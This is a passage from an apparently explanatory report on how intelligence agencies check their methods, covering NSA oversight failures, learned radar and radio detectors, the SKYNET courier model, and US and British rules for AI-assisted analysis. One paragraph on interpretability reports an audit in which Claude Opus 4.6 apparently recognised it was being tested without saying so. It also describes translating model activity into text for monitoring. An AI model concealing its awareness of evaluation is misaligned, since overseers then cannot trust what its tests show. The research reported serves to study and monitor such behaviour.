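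A similar problem forced NSA to delete data in 2018. Congress had ended the bulk programme in 2015 and replaced it with one in which phone companies kept the records and gave NSA only those connected with approved numbers. On 28 June 2018, NSA announced that its analysts had noticed irregularities in the records some months earlier, and that the companies had sent some records it had no authority to receive. Because it could not feasibly separate these from the valid ones, it had begun on 23 May to delete every call record obtained under the new programme since 2015. NSA said it had dealt with the cause and rechecked its intelligence reports to make sure they used only properly obtained records.

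Deleting all the records prevented analysts from continuing to use the invalid ones, but it also destroyed the valid ones and evidence that somebody might later need to re-examine a report. NSA did not explain in the announcement how it could be confident about the reports when it could not tell the valid records from the invalid ones. The reports may have been few enough to trace one by one, but outsiders have only the agency's assurance about them.

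### Outside oversight

Outsiders can ask questions that an agency's own staff have stopped asking, and some can compel an answer. Justice Department lawyers discovered the error about the alert list on 9 January 2009, when NSA staff briefed them on the phone-records programme. NSA's inspector general had assessed the programme's controls in September 2006. The agency's oversight had since concentrated on whether analysts were making permitted searches of the stored records, so it had not caught the mistake.

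The lawyers told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court on 15 January. NSA shut down the alert process on 24 January, according to the U.S. government's *Report of the US* (2009). Four days later the court ordered the government to explain itself in writing, and NSA's director responded by ordering the review of the whole system. The court had also asked whether it should punish anyone for the misstatements. By March the court itself was approving the numbers from which analysts could search.

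During the investigation, NSA's oversight staff discovered a database of phone records that analysts had been using since 2006 and nobody had audited. Sample audits then found no improper searches, but before January 2009 the staff could not have truthfully vouched for how the database was used. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online archive of court cases, the government told the court in June 2009 that NSA had put some search results in a database open to other agencies. In July the court ordered weekly reports on everything from the programme that NSA shared outside the agency.

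A court can be a strong check and still depend on what an agency chooses to tell it. The judges accepted the false account of the alert list for more than two years because NSA was their only source of information about it. Congress also relied on NSA's selection of evidence when it looked into the Gulf of Tonkin. Hanyok counted 59 signals intelligence products from 3 to 6 August 1964 that bore on the supposed attack. NSA's October chronology used six of them, all of which seemed to point to North Vietnamese aggression. NSA supplied material from that chronology to a Senate committee that investigated in 1968 and to another that asked about the affair in 1975.

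Giles objects that Lieutenant Colonel Delmar Lang had compiled the chronology for internal historical use, and that in 1972 the agency's deputy director gave a senior Senate staff member access to all of its material on the affair. The deputy director also told the staff member that the crucial intercept might refer to the battle of 2 August. This was eight years after the vote in Congress.

### Which safeguards worked

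Outside questioning has the best record. The Justice Department's lawyers found an error that NSA's own lawyers, managers and inspector general had missed, and the court made the agency examine the entire system. Testing worked in the same case once NSA checked the system against its requirements, component by component. In September 1964, NSA headquarters overruled a field station's alert within hours. In the Iraq case, imagery analysts recognised their mistake when they could compare their images with what inspectors and former commanders reported from the site.

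In each of these cases, someone compared an output, or the official description of a system, with something outside it. None of them had to understand every step of the method. For example, the lawyers who found the error in the alert list did not need to read its code. Except for the September correction, the checks came too late to prevent the failures that prompted them.

The evidence for the other safeguards is weaker. Public documents show that officials are responsible for MASINT methods and that analysts have people to call, but not that either arrangement has caught a bad result. ODNI's written rules allow caveats, but no published case shows a caveat preventing a mistake like the one at Al Musayyib. Agencies may well have such cases in their files. Failures are more likely than successes to lead to investigations and declassified histories, so these examples can show how safeguards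 fail but not how often.

Where nobody made an independent comparison, people tended to trust a result because of its source. Hanyok suspects that NSA left the Phu Bai alert alone because of an unspoken policy of not second-guessing field stations, which were closer to the action. The alert's top priority ensured that it reached the destroyers first, but priority indicates urgency, not accuracy. Giles wrote that the agency was in no position to contradict eyewitnesses on the ships, even as its analysts struggled to reconcile their reports with the intercepts. In 2006 a reviewer accepted a false description of the alert list because lawyers had written it. McNamara told the Senate in 1968 that the signals intelligence on the Gulf of Tonkin was "unimpeachable", although several of the people who had produced it had doubted its meaning from the first night.

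## What changes when a detector is learned from data

To build a learned detector, engineers collect labelled examples, have a program predict each label, and adjust the program's internal numbers over many thousands of comparisons until most of the predictions are right. They don't have to write down what distinguishes a tank from a truck, which is useful when they can't explain the difference. But without further tests, nobody knows which features of the examples the program depends on.

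### From labelled examples to a confidence score

Suppose a team wants to train a neural network to sort radar images into tanks, trucks and missile launchers. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground by combining the echoes that an aircraft or satellite receives as it moves. The team first labels images of known vehicles. A signature library also needs labelled measurements, and a wrong label does similar damage there. However, the specialists who write a library entry choose what to record, such as the width of a pulse. The network receives the whole image, including the grass around the vehicle, and nobody marks which pixels matter.

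A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. It multiplies the pixel values by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, typically sets negative totals to zero, and repeats the process on the new values, layer after layer. The last layer produces one number for each type of vehicle. If the numbers are 2 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for launcher, a standard formula turns them into fractions that add up to 1:

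p(tank) = e^2 / (e^2 + e^1 + e^0) = 0.67

The fractions for truck and launcher are 0.24 and 0.09. The software then calculates a loss, which measures how badly the network did on this image. The usual choice is

loss = −ln p(correct label)

If the vehicle is a tank, the loss is 0.41. If it is a launcher, the loss is 2.41. The software works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

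new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in weight)

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on one batch of images after another, usually going through the whole set several times. A matched filter also has weights, but a specialist can explain each one, as in the paint example. A large network has millions of weights, and the only general explanation for their values is that they reduced the loss.

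Next, the team tests the network on labelled images held out of training. This test is essential because a network can partly memorise its training images. A library-matching program needs such a test too, but its engineers can predict some of its mistakes, for instance by looking for overlapping entries.

The network reports the vehicle with the largest fraction, often with the fraction itself as a confidence score. A score of 0.67 looks more like a probability than a library distance of 1.1 does. But the three fractions add up to 1 whatever the image shows, so the network would also score a bulldozer as some mixture of tank, truck and launcher. Engineers can add a rule that rejects doubtful images, as they can with a library, but a network may give an unfamiliar vehicle a high score.

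### Recognising a vehicle by its background

For more than 25 years, the main public test of SAR vehicle recognition has been MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on 3,671 of these images and tested it on 3,203 others taken from a slightly different angle. The network identified 99.1 percent of the test images correctly.

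Shaya then blacked out the central square of every image, which contained the vehicle, leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide, and trained the network again. It still identified the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The backgrounds of each vehicle's images evidently have something in common across the training and test sets.

Shaya repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection covering 40 civilian vehicle models in five scenes. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network identified correctly. For MSTAR, the blacked-out square is smaller than in the test above.

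| What the network saw in training and testing | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 74.9 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle and its immediate surroundings | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Guessing | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The middle column probably overstates the network's performance. The collection's standard test randomly assigns 70 percent of the images to training and 30 percent to testing, so nearly duplicate images of the same vehicle, taken from neighbouring directions, can end up in both sets.

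For the last column, Shaya trained the networks on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on a factory, an urban area and woodland. The whole-image network was right 96.8 percent of the time on held-out images from the training scenes, but its accuracy fell by 74 percentage points in the new scenes. A network given images without the wider background did 8 points better in the new scenes, which suggests that the background contributed to the whole-image network's errors.

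These results don't show exactly how much a network relies on the background when it is also given the vehicle, because Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input. Background cannot explain most of the drop, since the network given mainly the vehicle fell from 94.7 percent in the training scenes to 30.8 percent in the new ones. Its square still included some ground around the vehicle, but the vehicle's own appearance in a radar image may also depend on where it stands.

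Accuracy also depends on the angle from which the radar looks down. In another experiment, Shaya gave every network the same number of training images but varied the angles at which the radar had taken them. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Covering more angles with the same number of images did not help. A network can thus fail much as the Nevada yield formula failed in Kazakhstan, but nobody has an equation for correcting the network's answer. Since the operator always knows the radar's angle, Shaya suggests having the system refer an image to an analyst when the nearest training angle is too far away.

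Shaya traces the background problem to German work of 2004 and 2005, which found that several recognition methods scored well by using ground clutter that the MSTAR training and test images had in common. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that this happened partly because the brightness of a vehicle relative to its surroundings followed similar patterns in both sets of images. Researchers therefore knew about the flaw for two decades while scores on the benchmark rose to 99 percent.

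### Recognising one radio among many of the same model

Researchers now train neural networks to find the tiny irregularities in a recorded signal that can distinguish one transmitter from others of the same model. An analyst might read the result as "the same radar that was at the port in May".

In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded radar pulses from 12 software-controlled radios, bought as a single batch to keep manufacturing differences small. A conventional constant-false-alarm-rate detector picked the pulses out of the recordings, so the networks they trained depended on an older method. The team used 80 percent of the pulses for training and the rest for testing. The networks' scores are macro-F1, the average across the 12 radios of a measure that penalises both missed pulses and wrong attributions; a perfect score is 1.

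The best network scored above 0.98 when the signal was about 300 times as strong as the noise. When the signal was only ten times as strong, the score fell to 0.71 for a plain pulse and 0.57 for a pulse that swept through a range of frequencies. When signal and noise were equally strong, the network did little better than guessing.

The high score is weaker evidence than it seems that a network could recognise the same radio in May and again in June. Each radio's training and test pulses came from a single four-second recording, through the same receiver channel, so anything peculiar to that recording would also identify the radio. The team also kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on the test pulses, so the test was not fully independent. White and colleagues made further recordings on a second day, through other channels and after heating the radios on a hot plate, and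 published them so that others can test for these problems.

Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Dataset and Experimental Testbed for Deep Learning-Based Bluetooth Device Fingerprinting*, recorded 31 Bluetooth devices under 16 combinations of day, place, temperature, frequency channel and receiver. They gave every device the same address so that a neural network could not identify devices by address instead of by hardware. They report that such networks are highly effective in the conditions they were trained in but often fail badly in new ones. Conditions can change even when a device stays in place, because these devices took about six minutes to warm up after being switched on.

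Accuracy across days and receivers is lower, but far better than chance. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a network designed to ignore differences between receivers. After training on one day's signals from two receivers, it identified transmitters through receivers absent from its training data with 68, 70 and 65 percent accuracy on the next three test days. Training on three receivers raised its average to 78 percent. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) reports more than 90 percent accuracy for a different method, but in simulation.

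In an older experiment, *The Day-After-Tomorrow* (2023), researchers connected a transmitter to a receiver by cable, which removed any effect of the surroundings. Their classifier still did worse if somebody had switched the radio off and on again between the training and test recordings. Without a restart, it could identify the radio even after a long interval. The restart alone was enough to cause the kind of poor results that many researchers had blamed on changes in the radio channel. The operator of a foreign radar can restart it at any time, so an agency would need to test across restarts before reporting that two intercepts came from the same radar.

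### NSA's search for al-Qaeda's couriers

Leaked NSA slides dated June 2012, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015), describe an early learned detector in signals intelligence. NSA wanted to identify couriers, who carry messages by hand for al-Qaeda's leaders, by how they used their phones. Ordinary collection starts from a selector that somebody has already linked to a target. This experiment instead ranked about 55 million selectors seen in Pakistan by how closely their use resembled that of known couriers.

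For each selector, staff calculated 80 features from records of calls and movements, such as the number of cell towers a phone had used and its average daily incoming calls. With only seven known couriers, they held out each in turn, trained the detector to distinguish the other six from ordinary Pakistani phone users, and checked how highly it scored the one held out. Their best method was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. The software fits each tree to a different random part of the data, so the trees differ, and combines their outputs into a score.

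With the threshold set to miss half the couriers, the detector wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of 100,000 randomly chosen selectors. Staff then looked for more training examples by searching NSA reports for the word "courier" and keeping mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent.

In a population of 55 million, that low rate still produces about 4,400 false alarms. If there were 200 couriers (an invented figure), the detector would find 100 of them, and about one flagged selector in 45 would belong to a courier. As with voice matching in a large pool, most matches would be wrong even though a match is strong evidence.

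The rates are uncertain. A rate of 0.008 percent on 100,000 selectors means eight false alarms, and with so few, counting error alone makes anything from about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms plausible in the full population. The miss rate is much less certain, because a threshold set at the middle of seven couriers' scores could miss anywhere from 18 to 82 percent of all couriers, even if those seven were typical. NSA also treated everyone in the random sample as innocent, which was nearly always right but could not be checked. The slides describe holding out the couriers but don't mention holding out the 100,000 other selectors. If staff trained and tested the detector on the same selectors, the false-alarm rates are too low.

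Ars Technica published the best-known criticism, in which Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group called the results scientifically unsound. He objected that NSA had too few known couriers to train the detector properly. NSA had other evidence that the detector worked, since 21 of the 500 highest-scoring selectors were already under collection, and a random choice of 500 would have included fewer than one on average. But a selector under collection need not belong to a courier, and NSA did not state whether it had used any of the 21 for training.

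Critics also pointed out that, among selectors that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score went to a number that NSA thought probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. NSA's slide names his employer and also labels him a member of al-Qaeda, without giving evidence. Defenders of the method replied that NSA had used it to look for people who behaved like couriers, and that a reporter who meets militants does travel and make calls like a courier. That is a fair explanation of the score, but it does not support the label, because call and travel records cannot show why somebody made a journey.

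Ars Technica suggested that the programme might have led to the deaths of innocent people. The slides describe preliminary results and contain no evidence that a score directed a strike. A second set of slides that The Intercept released lists the courier models alongside other methods, including looking for frequent changes of SIM card and for phones that only receive calls. Analysts then sort through the results.

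### Equal scores, different behaviour

If every launcher in a training set stands on gravel and every truck on grass, one network might learn the shape of the launcher and another the texture of gravel. Both would classify every test image correctly if the test images came from the same places, but the second would label a truck on gravel as a launcher. Engineers call this underspecification because the data and the test score do not determine which of several rules the network has learned.

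Shaya's experiments contain a milder version. Shaya compared the main network, which was first trained on ordinary photographs, with SARATR-X, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. Both scored 99.1 percent on MSTAR. Given only the background, SARATR-X scored 79.2 percent and the main network 73.3 percent. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. SARATR-X may instead just be better at using the background when nothing else is available, since the background-only scores again came from separately trained versions.

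The two networks also differed in the new scenes of ATRNet-STAR, where SARATR-X scored 16.8 percent and the other network 22.8. The collection's developers had tested the same two types of network and found the opposite order, with SARATR-X at 19.5 percent and the other at 16.5, so the details of training mattered at least as much as the choice of network. Training one network repeatedly with different random choices also changed its scores more in the new scenes, where the standard deviation was 0.8 points instead of 0.1.

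An agency choosing between these networks by their MSTAR scores would have no reason to prefer either. To tell them apart, it would have to test them on cases where the usual coincidences do not hold, such as trucks on gravel. Somebody must first suspect that a network is relying on the gravel, or collect test data from enough places that such a coincidence is unlikely to hold across all of them.

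### A confidence score is not an error rate

A network's confidence scores are calibrated if about 90 percent of the cases it scores at 0.9 are right. Engineers can check this on labelled data and rescale the scores if necessary. The check applies to the conditions in which they collected the data, much as a radar threshold depends on its model of the noise.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, measured what happens when conditions change. They used 71 recordings that a coastal radar at Yantai in China made over less than three days in November 2022, while the sea varied from fairly calm to rough. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and applied each one to the other 70. They then estimated each detector's error rate from its own confidence:

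estimated error rate = average of (1 − confidence)

A detector with an average confidence of 0.95 would have an estimated error rate of 5 percent. Because the researchers knew where the targets were, they could compare the estimates with the true rates. For the simplest task, deciding whether a target was present, the estimates were wrong by 32 percentage points on average. This average weights recordings with low and high error rates equally, so the many easy recordings do not dominate it. The estimates were generally too low, and they were worst where the detector was failing most, so a user who watched only the confidence scores would have had little warning.

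Zang and colleagues propose a better estimate, which measures how far the detector's outputs, taken together, depart from the proportions of targets and background in the training data. Its average error was 2.2 points. But an unusual number of targets, which is often what an analyst wants to know about, could make a working detector seem to be failing. If many more ships than usual entered the area and the detector found all of them, its outputs would still depart from the training proportions.

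Even a calibrated score can mislead if targets are rarer in use than in training, just as a voice match means less in a large pool of calls. Suppose a network was trained on equal numbers of launchers and trucks. Where trucks outnumber launchers 50 to 1, its score of 0.9 for a launcher means a probability of only about 15 percent. An analyst who reads "launcher, 90 percent confidence" needs to know how often the detector has been right at that score on similar images with a similar mix of vehicles.

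### Retraining changes the instrument

When sea conditions change or a new vehicle appears, engineers can retrain a detector on recent data. Retraining changes the detector's weights, so the error rates measured for the old version no longer apply. Suppose the old version classified 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new one classifies 920 correctly. The new version is better overall, but all 80 of its errors could be on images that the old version got right.

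Adding an entry to a signature library has more predictable effects than training a neural network on new examples. The new entry may become the best match, but the distances to all the other entries stay the same. In a neural network the classes share weights, so training on new examples of one vehicle can change the scores for every other vehicle.

In one experiment, Shaya measured this effect by training networks to identify 40 civilian vehicles. When all the training images were taken at a 15-degree angle, the networks correctly identified 41 percent of images taken at 45 degrees. Shaya then replaced half of the training images for 30 of the vehicles with images taken at 45 degrees, and left the images of the other ten unchanged. Accuracy at 45 degrees rose to 81 percent for the 30 vehicles but fell to 29 percent for the other ten.

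On test images at 60 degrees, accuracy for the ten vehicles without new data fell from 22 to 9 percent, and the network misidentified about nine in ten of their images as one of the other 30 vehicles. Shaya suspects that it had learned to treat the look of the new angle as a sign of those 30. A user who checked only the vehicles with new data would have approved the update.

The extra training examples cut the false-alarm rate of NSA's courier detector by more than 95 percent, but its ranking of the couriers got worse. The average of 1/rank for the couriers, which is higher when they appear nearer the top of the list, fell from about 0.10 to 0.07.

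Engineers who lack confirmed labels sometimes retrain a detector on its own outputs. Zang and colleagues warn that errors can then accumulate. If a network has mistaken a fishing boat for a patrol boat, retraining on that label makes it more likely to repeat the mistake. They recommend retraining only when there is evidence that performance has fallen substantially.

### What explanation tools reveal

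Engineers can investigate what a network relies on, even though they cannot read its reasons from its weights. One tool produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the answer. Shaya recounts a 2018 study of an MSTAR network that was 97.6 percent accurate, in which such maps showed that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. A specialist looking at the maps would have seen the problem without having to test the network on a new scene.

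Another tool, the Shapley value, divides a score among the parts of an image by averaging how much each part adds over every order in which the parts could be added. In Shaya's MSTAR figures, accuracy is 10 percent with neither vehicle nor background, 74.9 with the background alone, 98.5 with the vehicle alone and 99.1 with both. The vehicle adds 88.5 points if it comes first and 24.2 if it comes second, an average of about 56. The background adds 64.9 points if first and 0.6 if second, an average of about 33. Because these figures come from separately trained networks, they show how informative each part is, not how one network used it. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* used the method to measure the contribution of clutter to the classifiers' results.

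Such tools show where in an image the evidence lies, but not what the network does with it. Researchers have made more ambitious attempts with large language models, which produce text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. A good reconstruction implies that the description preserved much of the information. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

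Researchers still cannot fully explain how neural networks work. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding them and now gave priority to safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic translates its models' internal activity into text to help monitor them, but the team does not consider this method reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

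This work may not carry over easily to radar, because the describing model in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method starts as a copy of the language model it explains, and a network that only sorts radar images cannot write sentences. Blacking out part of the image or changing the background is a cruder way to examine such a network, but anyone can measure the result.

### Rerunning a detector on the same data

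One advantage of learned detectors over some older methods is better performance. White and colleagues also tried a simpler program on their radar pulses, which compared each new pulse with the most similar training pulses, much as a library search would. On pulses that swept through a range of frequencies, it scored only 0.56 with very little noise, while the best network scored above 0.98 with somewhat more noise. A library built by specialists might have done better, but the networks found differences between nominally identical radios without anyone specifying what to look for.

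Engineers can also repeat experiments on a scale impossible with most physical instruments. Shaya trained 42 networks to study the effect of viewing angle, and Zang and colleagues compared predicted and true error rates in 560 combinations of detector and recording. By contrast, American seismologists had to wait until 1988 to measure one Soviet explosion on site. The supply of labelled data still limits engineers, because they cannot use extra computing to find out what a vehicle in an unfamiliar place really was.

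Two teams that disagree about a learned detector can run it on the same data, or run rival detectors on the same images and examine the cases where the results differ. The panel that studied the Vela flash could not have the satellite record the signal again, and Hanyok could not check the 1964 translation against the original text, which no longer existed. Conventional software can also be rerun, so this advantage is not unique to machine learning. An agency can rerun a learned detector on an old case only if it kept the original recording, the software that prepared it and the exact weights in use at the time. If it kept all three and later finds a fault, it can run the corrected detector on every old case and list the reports whose conclusions would change.

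## How learned detectors are tested, approved and reported

An agency that wants to use a learned detector must decide whether it is good enough, how often to retest it, and what to tell people who read its results. In the United States, the main rules are in ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as ICD 505, which the outgoing director of national intelligence signed on 17 January 2025. ODNI defines AI as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to pursue objectives that people set. This seems to cover the statistical speech recognisers that agencies have used for decades as well as neural networks, because the definition does not depend on how new the technique is.

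### Approval and testing under ICD 505

If an agency has a network that flags missile launchers in radar images, ICD 505 requires a process for deciding whether to accept the network and whether it suits the intended use. The same applies to reuse, so a team that wants to use the network in a different region can't rely on the earlier approval alone. This rule is sensible because the accuracy of Shaya's vehicle recogniser fell from 97 to 23 percent when the scenery changed.

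ODNI lets each agency decide what the evaluation includes. The directive sets no maximum false-alarm rate or minimum number of test cases, and it does not require test images from places absent from the training data. Some freedom is unavoidable, because an error rate that is acceptable for sorting photographs may be too high for warning of an attack. But two agencies could both comply with the directive and approve the same network for the same purpose after tests of very different difficulty.

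After approval, the agency must keep testing for "unexpected performance shifts", either continuously or at intervals it chooses. An annual test would miss changes like those Zang and colleagues found in radar detectors, which lost much of their accuracy as the sea changed over less than three days.

ODNI also requires periodic audits of performance and compliance, and wants minimum standards for documenting training data. Those standards must cover at least synthetic data, data altered to create extra examples, and values filled in for missing measurements. If the agency had few real pictures of launchers and trained the network mostly on simulated ones, a specialist could learn that from the documentation.

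Agencies must register each model in a central inventory that staff across the intelligence agencies can search, with separate registries for models too sensitive to list there. ODNI's chief AI officer decides what an entry contains. The directive doesn't require entries to include test results, but if they did, an all-source analyst with access could look up a detector's results much as she might look up a human source's reporting record.

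The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces intelligence from satellite imagery, announced a pilot scheme in 2024 to accredit AI models by evaluating how their developers built and tested them. In 2025 its director described intelligence products that software had made without human involvement, and a template for disclosing this to readers. Sound accreditation would give readers a reason to rely on such a product even when its label shows that no person checked it.

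### The rescinded framework

Part of ICD 505 depends on documents that no longer apply. ODNI required agencies to manage AI risks through a framework that would include at least the restrictions and risk practices in a presidential memorandum of October 2024 and the national-security AI framework issued with it. On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The rescinded guidance almost certainly includes the 2024 framework.

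ICD 505 itself probably remains in force. It draws its authority from the National Security Act and other law, and a copy of ODNI's public list of directives saved in July 2026 still includes it. Its provisions on approval, audits, registration and notice can be understood without the rescinded documents. But for minimum risk practices, it refers agencies to rules the president has withdrawn.

The new memorandum set deadlines for replacements. A governance policy for AI in national security systems was due within 90 days, by 3 September, and standardised methods for testing and evaluation were due within 120 days, by 3 October. Neither seems to have been published. The testing methods may exist in classified form, since officials were to submit them "at appropriate classification levels" and publish them only where appropriate. Agencies must then make their own policies consistent with the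 new ones and review them every year, so ICD 505 is likely to change.

Supporters of the new approach can point out that the White House still requires testing and has defined its terms usefully. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". A network that recognises trucks only against familiar backgrounds would fail that description. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the privacy group EPIC objects that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect rights, whereas the old framework set out concrete steps. EPIC is concerned with civil liberties, but its objection also applies to accuracy, because agencies will have no common test for robustness until the testing methods arrive.

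The administration says its priority is faster adoption of AI. In March an official described plans for a policy framework and standards to speed up its use across the agencies, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). Common standards could support both testing and faster adoption, because an agency that trusts another's tests would not need to repeat them.

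### What readers are told

ICD 505 requires agencies to tell recipients of intelligence data, for example with a watermark, when AI "produced or substantially influenced" it. Agencies may withhold the notice to protect operations, security, or sources and methods.

A reader of a launcher report would learn from the notice that software was involved. The notice need not include which model was used, how it performed in tests or whether a person looked at the image. ODNI also does not define "substantially". Software surely influences the text when it drafts a translation and a linguist corrects a few words. If it only picked the recording out of 10,000 others and a linguist translated it from scratch, the linguist wrote every word, but the analyst may still want to know which recordings the software passed over.

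Federal News Network reported that ODNI signed a separate citation standard, ICS 206-01, on 2 December 2024, covering publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence. According to MeriTalk, it explains how to cite AI-generated reports and AI services, including generative systems and classification models, and how to describe a source's credibility. ODNI also acknowledged that some new technologies may not fit the standard's categories.

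Under that standard, an analyst who uses a commercial service to count ships in purchased satellite images has explicit instructions for citing the classifier. Those instructions do not cover a secret report based on a government sonar classifier, so an analyst who reads one must rely on the general notice rule, with its exceptions for secrecy, and on whatever the collecting agency wrote in its source description.

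The analytic standards, set out in ICD 203, have barely changed since 2015. *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence agencies' public website, dates the latest revision to June 2023, but the changes since 2015 are technical. One reorganised the office of the ombuds, who hears complaints about biased or politicised analysis, and another requires annual training. The directive still does not mention AI. Agencies must regularly grade finished analysis against the standards, but a reviewer grading a well-sourced paper is not instructed to check whether the detector used for one of its sources worked.

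### Extending the analytic standards to AI

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a senior US intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard, proposed amending the standards. He asked what a generative tool would have to do for its user to meet two of the nine: separating information from judgment, and considering alternatives. One of his examples is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drives through stop lights and goes the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that summarises this as "drove evasively" has replaced an observation with an interpretation. McMahon would have the tool list what the surveillance team saw, cite the report, and state any claim about counter-surveillance separately, with a source for what such behaviour looks like.

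He also wanted the tool to revise its interpretation if a later report showed that somebody else had been driving, and to explain why it preferred one explanation to another. These demands are reasonable for a system that writes prose, but they fit a launcher detector poorly, because it outputs a label and a score and there may be no sentence in any document for it to cite.

McMahon proposed adding a requirement to the standard on objectivity. Analysts who use generative AI to inform a judgment would have to "rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He had read studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own, and he feared analysts would do the same. The requirement would make it harder for an analyst to defend a mistake by saying the software suggested it.

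He limited the amendment to assessments and judgments. He left out the potentially large volume of data that AI had already processed because, he concedes, an analyst may not know when or how AI helped produce the findings she starts from. ICD 203 already calls for analysts to describe their methodologies, which could include a note on AI, but an analyst required to attest to AI's role in those findings often could not do so truthfully.

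The limit leaves out most of the detectors that matter for technical collection. An analyst could write every word herself and explain her reasoning perfectly while relying throughout on a mislabelled radar image. McMahon argues elsewhere in the paper that analysts need to understand and explain how a tool reached its results before they can trust it. For upstream processing, that is too much to ask of one person, so the obligation would have to fall on the collecting agency. He also recommends that tools follow principles from NIST, including that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. This principle suits a detector better than his proposed amendment does, but the sea-radar tests showed that the detector's own confidence is a poor way to enforce it.

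*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) turns the analytic standards into a checklist for rating the AI system instead of the finished analysis. The standard on sources becomes a question about the data behind an output, and the standard on uncertainty becomes a question about how the system reports uncertainty. A developer can complete the scorecard long before any analyst sees a result, so it covers the upstream processing that McMahon set aside.

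The evidence for the scorecard concerns trust more than accuracy. Salehi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, built high-scoring and low-scoring versions of two tools, one for checking identities and one for summarising text, and had 177 subject-matter experts use them. People's trust in a tool closely tracked the scorecard rating they gave it. The researchers cautioned that a higher rating might not mean that the person and the tool performed better together. An agency would therefore still have to measure a tool's errors separately.

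### What British officials asked for

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, examines how to handle AI in all-source intelligence assessments. It was commissioned by Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes such assessments for ministers, and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran an exercise for 16 senior officials from across government.

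The officials in the exercise had to respond to an election threat using assessments that drew on a fictitious but technically plausible machine-learning classifier. They scrutinised its results much harder than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with outputs nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources people could interpret. They were more willing to trust AI to identify an event than to determine its cause. They thought a classifier result could justify further investigation, but not high-stakes action by itself.

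Only a minority of the participants asked about the system's past use, evaluation or training. The officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One said they knew too little about AI to feel confident deciding. More technical detail would not have helped that person much. Another participant could not have made a policy decision without experts discussing the model first.

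Hughes and colleagues warn that the officials may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. An exercise about AI also prompts participants to ask about AI. The same officials might have accepted a sentence from a radar report without asking how the radar's threshold was chosen. No group received the same finding from an older kind of detector, so the study cannot show how much of their caution was due to the word "AI". Their extra demands may mean that they are too suspicious of learned detectors or not suspicious enough of everything else.

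The study also recommends checking one model against another, but this check helps little if both models were trained on images in which launchers always stood on gravel.

Hughes and colleagues propose reducing technical detail in stages. The all-source analyst would have access to error rates, performance at different thresholds and information about the training data. These would be combined into two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then into one "statistical confidence" rating that helps the analyst choose standard probability terms for her assessment. The most senior reader would see a plain judgment, with a technical annex available on request.

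Ministers need plain judgments, but the single rating attached to a model cannot show what matters most, which is how often a flagged case is real in the population being searched. If there were 200 couriers, the invented total used earlier, NSA's courier detector would have classified 99.99 percent of all selectors correctly, yet nearly all of those it flagged would have been false alarms. A program that never flagged anyone would have been even more accurate.

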